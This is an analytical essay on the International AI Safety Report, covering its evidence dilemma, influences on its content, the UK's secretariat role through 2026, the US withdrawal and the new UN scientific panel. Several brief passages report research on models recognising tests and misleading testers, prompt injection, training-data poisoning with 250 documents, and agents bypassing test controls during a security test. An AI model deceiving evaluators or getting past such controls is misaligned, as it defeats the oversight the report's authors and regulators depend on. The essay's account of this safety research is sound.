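The International AI Safety Report mentioned two approaches that might make the choice easier. Companies can commit in advance to specific precautions if tests reveal a dangerous capability, or they may have to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it. Both approaches depend on tests that the report described as inadequate, so the dilemma was harder to resolve than the summary suggests.

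### Whether the dilemma favours early regulation

The Report is supposed to be neutral on policy, but its account of the dilemma leans slightly towards acting early. It describes the downside of acting too soon as a wasted measure and the downside of waiting as potentially irreversible. Early rules can also do harm by delaying useful products or protecting large companies from smaller rivals, which the short statement of the dilemma does not mention. But the Report also tells policymakers, in its chapter on loss of control, to consider the costs of preparing for a risk that might never arrive.

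The International AI Safety Report departs most plainly from neutrality on jobs, where it gives advice that few readers would object to. After reviewing the lasting damage that unemployment does to income and health, it concluded that the findings "underscore the importance of policy measures to support affected workers".

Computer Weekly's *First international AI safety report published* took the opposite view and overstated the report's uncertainty, saying that it drew no definitive conclusions on any risk it assessed. The report described several harms, including scams and biased outputs, as well established, and its uncertainty was mostly about the future.

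People already disagreed about how much evidence governments should require before making AI policy. In December 2024, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should create new rules only once they understood the marginal risks of AI. Also in 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal" policies. Seven of the 17 also contributed to the January edition, including Bommasani as a writer and Arvind Narayanan as a senior adviser.

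The month after the report came out, another of its writers, Stephen Casper, answered them in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). He and his co-authors address the same choice as the evidence dilemma, though they do not use that name. They warn that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and that too high a standard of evidence can prevent governments from ever getting the evidence they want.

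Casper and colleagues' main contribution is a distinction between two kinds of regulation. "Substantive" rules limit what developers may do with AI, as a ban on a food ingredient does for food makers. "Process" rules limit how they do it, often by making them document and report their work, as nutrition labels do. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason not to postpone process rules, since these produce the missing evidence. If a government requires companies to register their largest models, for example, the worst likely result is some unnecessary paperwork.

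This largely resolves the dilemma when the problem is a lack of information, because a government can act now to learn more. But independent risk assessments and continuous monitoring are expensive, and Casper and colleagues reply only that large developers have already promised to do much of this. It also does not help a government that must decide today whether to block a particular model.

The two camps also agree more than they appear to. Bommasani and his co-authors had called for registration, incident reporting and monitoring, but did not specify what regulators should do. The UK had done little of this. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues looked for 15 measures for gathering evidence and found only one in the UK, the institute itself.

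### Present and future harms

Some critics of AI safety research think speculation about catastrophe distracts from harms people already suffer. Kapoor told Ali that over the previous couple of years the wider debate had shifted drastically from evidence-based safety to "speculation and existential risks". But he valued the Report because it brought together experts with "wildly different opinions" and recorded where they disagreed.

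Loss of control and biological and chemical weapons fill about 19 of the 87 pages on individual risks, and the longest chapter is about the environment, so the page counts do not support the charge against this edition. But the opening pages give loss of control and these weapons more weight. The Chair's note and the evidence dilemma both concern sudden advances, and a minister who read only those pages would think mostly about the future.

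Casper and colleagues worry, conversely, that a policy that relies on existing evidence will neglect disasters that have not happened yet. Engineers took false comfort from the Challenger space shuttle's nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

They also show why the division between present and future harms can mislead, since a harm that is hard to measure is at a disadvantage whether or not it is happening now. Subtle bias in language models is a present harm, but it is difficult to measure, and research from a few rich countries may miss caste discrimination in India. Demands for proof can block action on present harms too. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at Stanford University, dismissed rules against AI discrimination, saying there had been no "massive evidence" of a problem.

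The argument continued at a session on the 2026 edition. Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the first edition, asked for more attention to manipulation, social cohesion and anxiety about jobs, according to a summary in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*.

### Whether a review of risks can be balanced

The January edition keeps the interim report's focus on risks but now acknowledges that sound policy also requires weighing benefits. The section on open-weight models comes closest to weighing them, because the idea of marginal risk led to a discussion of what openness is good for.

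The Paris summit showed that a focus on risks had little appeal for some governments. The US Vice President, J.D. Vance, argued there that restricting AI would unfairly benefit established companies and paralyse a promising technology. Kapoor had some sympathy with him, and told Ali that Vance was partly resisting the idea that safety meant shutting AI down. But Kapoor also warned that if governments openly rejected safety, companies would take ever greater risks.

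In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said that love for his children had led him to devote the rest of his life to reducing the risks of AI, after years as "a huge proponent of the benefits". Someone with that commitment may find ambiguous evidence more alarming than a sceptic would. He appointed sceptics, and according to the front matter the text does not represent his personal views, but he had the final say on its wording.

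### Industry and government influence

The presence of officials on the panel contradicts the government's claim that neither industry nor governments influenced the content. So do the next two sentences on its web page, where the government describes "valuable input" from industry leaders and explains that the Chair and writers included feedback "where needed". Bengio thanked the companies and civil society groups for making the text more comprehensive. In Silicon Republic, Ireland's representative, Ciarán Seoighe, also mentioned feedback from industry and government groups.

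The chapter on jobs cites the right to work in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Ireland had asked for references of this kind, so the citation may reflect government influence.

Some contributors had commercial ties as well. Casper and colleagues criticise the article by Bommasani and others because five of its authors did not disclose their links to companies. Two of the five, Percy Liang and Gaël Varoquaux, were senior advisers to the Report, whose list of contributors gives only their academic posts. In its rules, the UK had promised openness about contributors' interests, though such ties do not prove bias.

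Companies probably influenced the report most through the evidence they supplied. OpenAI is not among the listed reviewers, but the figures on biological weapons came from its own tests, and much of the new evidence on loss of control came from tests it ran or commissioned. Bengio and the writers warned that economic incentives may bias companies' findings about their own systems, but without independent access to the newest models, they had few other results to use.

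## The UK's role after the first edition, February 2025 to December 2026

When the UK government published the first full edition in January 2025, it promised to keep providing the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". It said that the participating countries had accepted this arrangement and that Bengio would remain Chair for 2025. Officials gave no end date and did not explain who would choose the new home, so the UK would stay responsible by default until the other countries agreed on a replacement.

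### The Paris summit and the renamed institute

The political agreement behind the Report weakened almost at once. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the UK and the United States declined to sign the closing declaration. Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* reported that the British government had not explained its decision while the summit was still in session, and that the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, did not attend. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, found "deep fractures" in international AI governance. It suggested that a narrower focus on security risks might be more practical than the broad consensus the UK had sought at Bletchley.

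The British government was already moving that way. In the same month it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

Neither decision withdrew the UK's promise, since a government can reject a political declaration and still pay for a review of research. But the Report depended on the summits for its deadlines and much of its audience, so as the summits weakened, it became more dependent on the UK, the only government that had agreed to staff it.

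Bengio also kept his ties to the institute after it was renamed. The UK AI Security Institute lists him as an advisory board member on the page for its Frontier AI Trends Report.

### A new website and two Key Updates

In October 2025 the Report moved from the UK government's website to its own. The government withdrew its page for the January edition and directed readers to the new site for all future publications. PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), which announced the next publication, was issued from Montreal, where Mila is based.

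The move made the Report look more international but did not change who owned it. The two short reports that followed that autumn have DSIT research numbers, Crown ownership notices and a DSIT email address for enquiries.

Bengio introduced the Key Updates because AI was changing too quickly for a yearly publication. He wrote about this in Transformer with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, the lead writers of the second edition. Their article, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, gives the example of reasoning models such as o1, which were a recent development with uncertain implications in January 2025. By October, they were "background infrastructure" that millions of people used every day.

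The first Key Update, dated 15 October, covered capabilities and their implications for risk. It reported that the best models now solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. On one set of software and reasoning tasks, AI agents could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person over two hours, compared with 18 minutes a year earlier. But success rates on realistic workplace tasks remained low, and overall employment and wages had changed little. A few laboratory studies had also found that models could recognise a test and mislead the people running it.

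The second update, published on 25 November, covered safeguards and risk management, where progress was mixed. Developers had made models somewhat more resistant to "prompt injection", in which an attacker writes inputs designed to get round the safeguards, but attackers given ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. In research cited in the update, as few as 250 malicious documents added to a model's training data could make it misbehave in response to particular prompts. At least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, more than twice as many as a year before.

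The updates were better than the note on o3 that Bengio had added to the front of the January edition, because they assessed new evidence instead of only warning readers about it. Their timing was less helpful, since both came out more than eight months after the first edition, and the second only ten weeks before the next full one.

### The second edition

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition on 3 February 2026, ahead of India's AI Impact Summit later that month. The most important change was a narrower focus on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, which left out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The contents list has no chapter on the global research divide, although Bengio had promised in 2024 to expand coverage of the subject. It has new chapters on human autonomy and on how society can withstand harms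 from AI.

Bengio wrote in his foreword that the Report was narrowed because careful analysis is especially valuable at the frontier, where uncertainty is high, and because a narrower Report would complement the work of a new scientific panel at the United Nations. He wrote that the decision followed "extensive consultation" but did not say who had asked for it. The new scope fits the security focus of the renamed institute, but this is not evidence that British officials pressed for it.

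The change gave critics of the Report's priorities a stronger case than they had in 2025. Loss of control and biological and chemical weapons now take up about 15 of the 51 pages on individual risks (29%), up from 22% in the first edition. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called in his foreword for fair access to data and computing power, which is close to one of the subjects the Report had dropped. However, many of the remaining pages cover harms that were already happening, such as fraud and cyberattacks.

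The second change was that the report made more use of forecasts, drawing on research from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to describe more specific scenarios for 2030. According to TIME, experts predicted that if progress continued at the same pace, AI would by then complete well-defined software tasks that take engineers several days.

Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They also reported growing evidence that attackers were using AI in real cyberattacks and that models could distinguish tests from real use.

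The second edition also reworded the evidence dilemma, warning that early action can entrench ineffective measures, where the first had warned mainly of wasted ones. Entrenchment is a more serious problem because governments find established rules hard to remove. The new wording is more even-handed, though it still does not mention the benefits that a bad rule might prevent.

The number of companies that reviewed the drafts grew from 14 to 18, and the number of civil society reviewers rose from 19 to 30. The list of companies now included OpenAI but not Zhipu, the Chinese developer on the earlier list.

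The UK continued to play a large part in running the project. The front matter lists nine secretariat staff at the institute and five at Mila. The Crown again owns the text. Kanishka Narayan, a British minister, wrote that he was "delighted to present" the report but did not mention the search for a permanent home.

### The US decision and what "backing" means

In July 2025 Bengio's advisory panel still had an American nominee, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the US Department of Commerce. Both Key Updates that autumn referred to representatives of 30 countries. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) listed 29 countries, and the United States was no longer among them.

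Bengio confirmed to TIME that the US had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. TIME could not establish whether American officials objected to the content or were withdrawing from international agreements in general, as they had from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January. The Department of Commerce did not respond to TIME's questions.

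The rules of February 2024 had no step at which governments approved the text, so it is unclear what there was to sign. In practice, the US seems to have refused to let its name appear on the panel list.

The Report's own publicity had encouraged a stronger reading. In October 2025, PR Newswire's release stated that over 30 countries and international organisations "backed" the Report. The February 2026 release, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), instead stated that the backing came from an advisory panel with nominees from those countries and organisations. The new wording is more accurate, because the front matter specifies that the panel "provided technical feedback only".

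A government that "backs" the Report has sent someone to comment on it and is willing to be associated with the result, but it has not accepted the findings or promised to act on them. The effect of the US decision is therefore limited. Researchers at American universities still wrote much of the text, and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI still reviewed it. The main practical loss is that the Report now has no official nominee to promote its findings in the country with most of the leading AI developers, as panel members are supposed to do in their own countries.

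### The United Nations panel

The most obvious candidate for a permanent home is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, the Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. At their first meeting in March, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

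The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report on 1 July, ahead of a meeting of governments in Geneva. The United Nations (2026) called it the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The International AI Safety Report had assessed the risks a year and a half earlier, so the claim to be first depends on the new assessment being global and covering opportunities.

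| | The Report | The UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | UK statement at the 2023 summit | General Assembly resolution of 2025 |
| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Writers | More than 30, led by the Chair | 40 members with three-year terms |
| Final decision on the text | The Chair | Broad consensus of the members |
| Role of governments | Nominees comment on drafts | The General Assembly appoints members but does not approve findings |
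| Secretariat | The institute and Mila | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |
| Known funders | UK government | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |

The two projects share several people besides Bengio. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are members of the UN panel and were senior advisers on the Report's second edition. Balaraman Ravindran, also a member of the UN panel, was India's nominee to the Report's advisory panel in July 2025. The UN's nominee was Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat.

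The UK has much less influence at the UN. One of the 40 members, Sonia Livingstone, is British, but she serves in a personal capacity, and the UK is not on the list of donors.

### One body or two

In their 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, Pouget and colleagues wanted a slow UN assessment, shaped by governments, alongside a fast one like Bengio's. The UN instead created a panel whose findings need no approval from governments. Its members finished their first report within about three months of first meeting, with three days of meetings in person and over 60 meetings online. Matt Clifford was right in 2023 that the UN would take a long time to set up a process, since nearly three years passed between the Bletchley summit and the preliminary report. But now that the panel exists, speed is a weaker reason for keeping a separate report.

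The Report's narrower scope is a better reason. The UN panel has to cover health, education, agriculture, human rights and culture as well as security, and its preliminary report is about a quarter as long as the Report's second edition. The Report gives a more detailed account of what is known about loss of control. A narrow scope also gives countries less to disagree about.

Both sides describe their work as complementary, but it overlaps. The UN panel also took general-purpose AI as its main topic, and it warned that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Like the Report, it described an "evidence dilemma". In September 2026, the panel also addressed the kind of emerging risk in which the Report had chosen to specialise. After AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security test, the panel warned that safeguards were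 "unravelling", according to International Business Times UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026).

Agreement between the two reports is less convincing than it would normally be, because Bengio leads both and they draw on much of the same research. They also compete for a small number of qualified experts and for the attention of ministers, who may read neither if they cannot tell the reports apart.

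Moving the Report to the UN would end its dependence on a single government but leave some questions about independence open. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* criticises the panel for relying partly on a private fund with roots in technology wealth. It also calls for the panel to publish each member's interests, which members have to disclose to the UN but not to the public. The Report's contributor lists don't include contributors' interests either.

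A move would not necessarily bring the United States back either. Two Americans sit on the UN panel, but as individuals. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the US took part in the Geneva meeting only at working level and that its speaker emphasised adoption and economic growth. The OECD could also host the Report, as it already has a seat on the Report's panel and contributes research. But China is not an OECD member, and Chinese participation was one of the UK's main achievements at Bletchley.

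On balance, having two bodies is justified only while the Report stays narrower and more detailed than the UN's work. The UK also has an interest in keeping them separate, since it would lose the secretariat in a merger.

### The end of DSIT and the position in December 2026

In July 2026 the UK government abolished DSIT and moved AI policy and engagement with the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. The government as a whole had promised to provide a secretariat, so abolishing DSIT does not end that commitment. But much of the administration was in DSIT's name, including the address for enquiries and the contract with Mila, which was due to end in about April 2026.

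The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a firmer timetable. Its next annual report will inform a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

As of early December 2026, neither the UK government nor Bengio appears to have announced a permanent home for the Report or a date for a third edition. A third edition may still be in preparation, and if it follows the schedule of the first two, it will come out in January or February 2027. In January 2025, the government promised Bengio's position only for that year. He stayed on for the second edition, but nobody appears to have publicly committed to a chair for a third.
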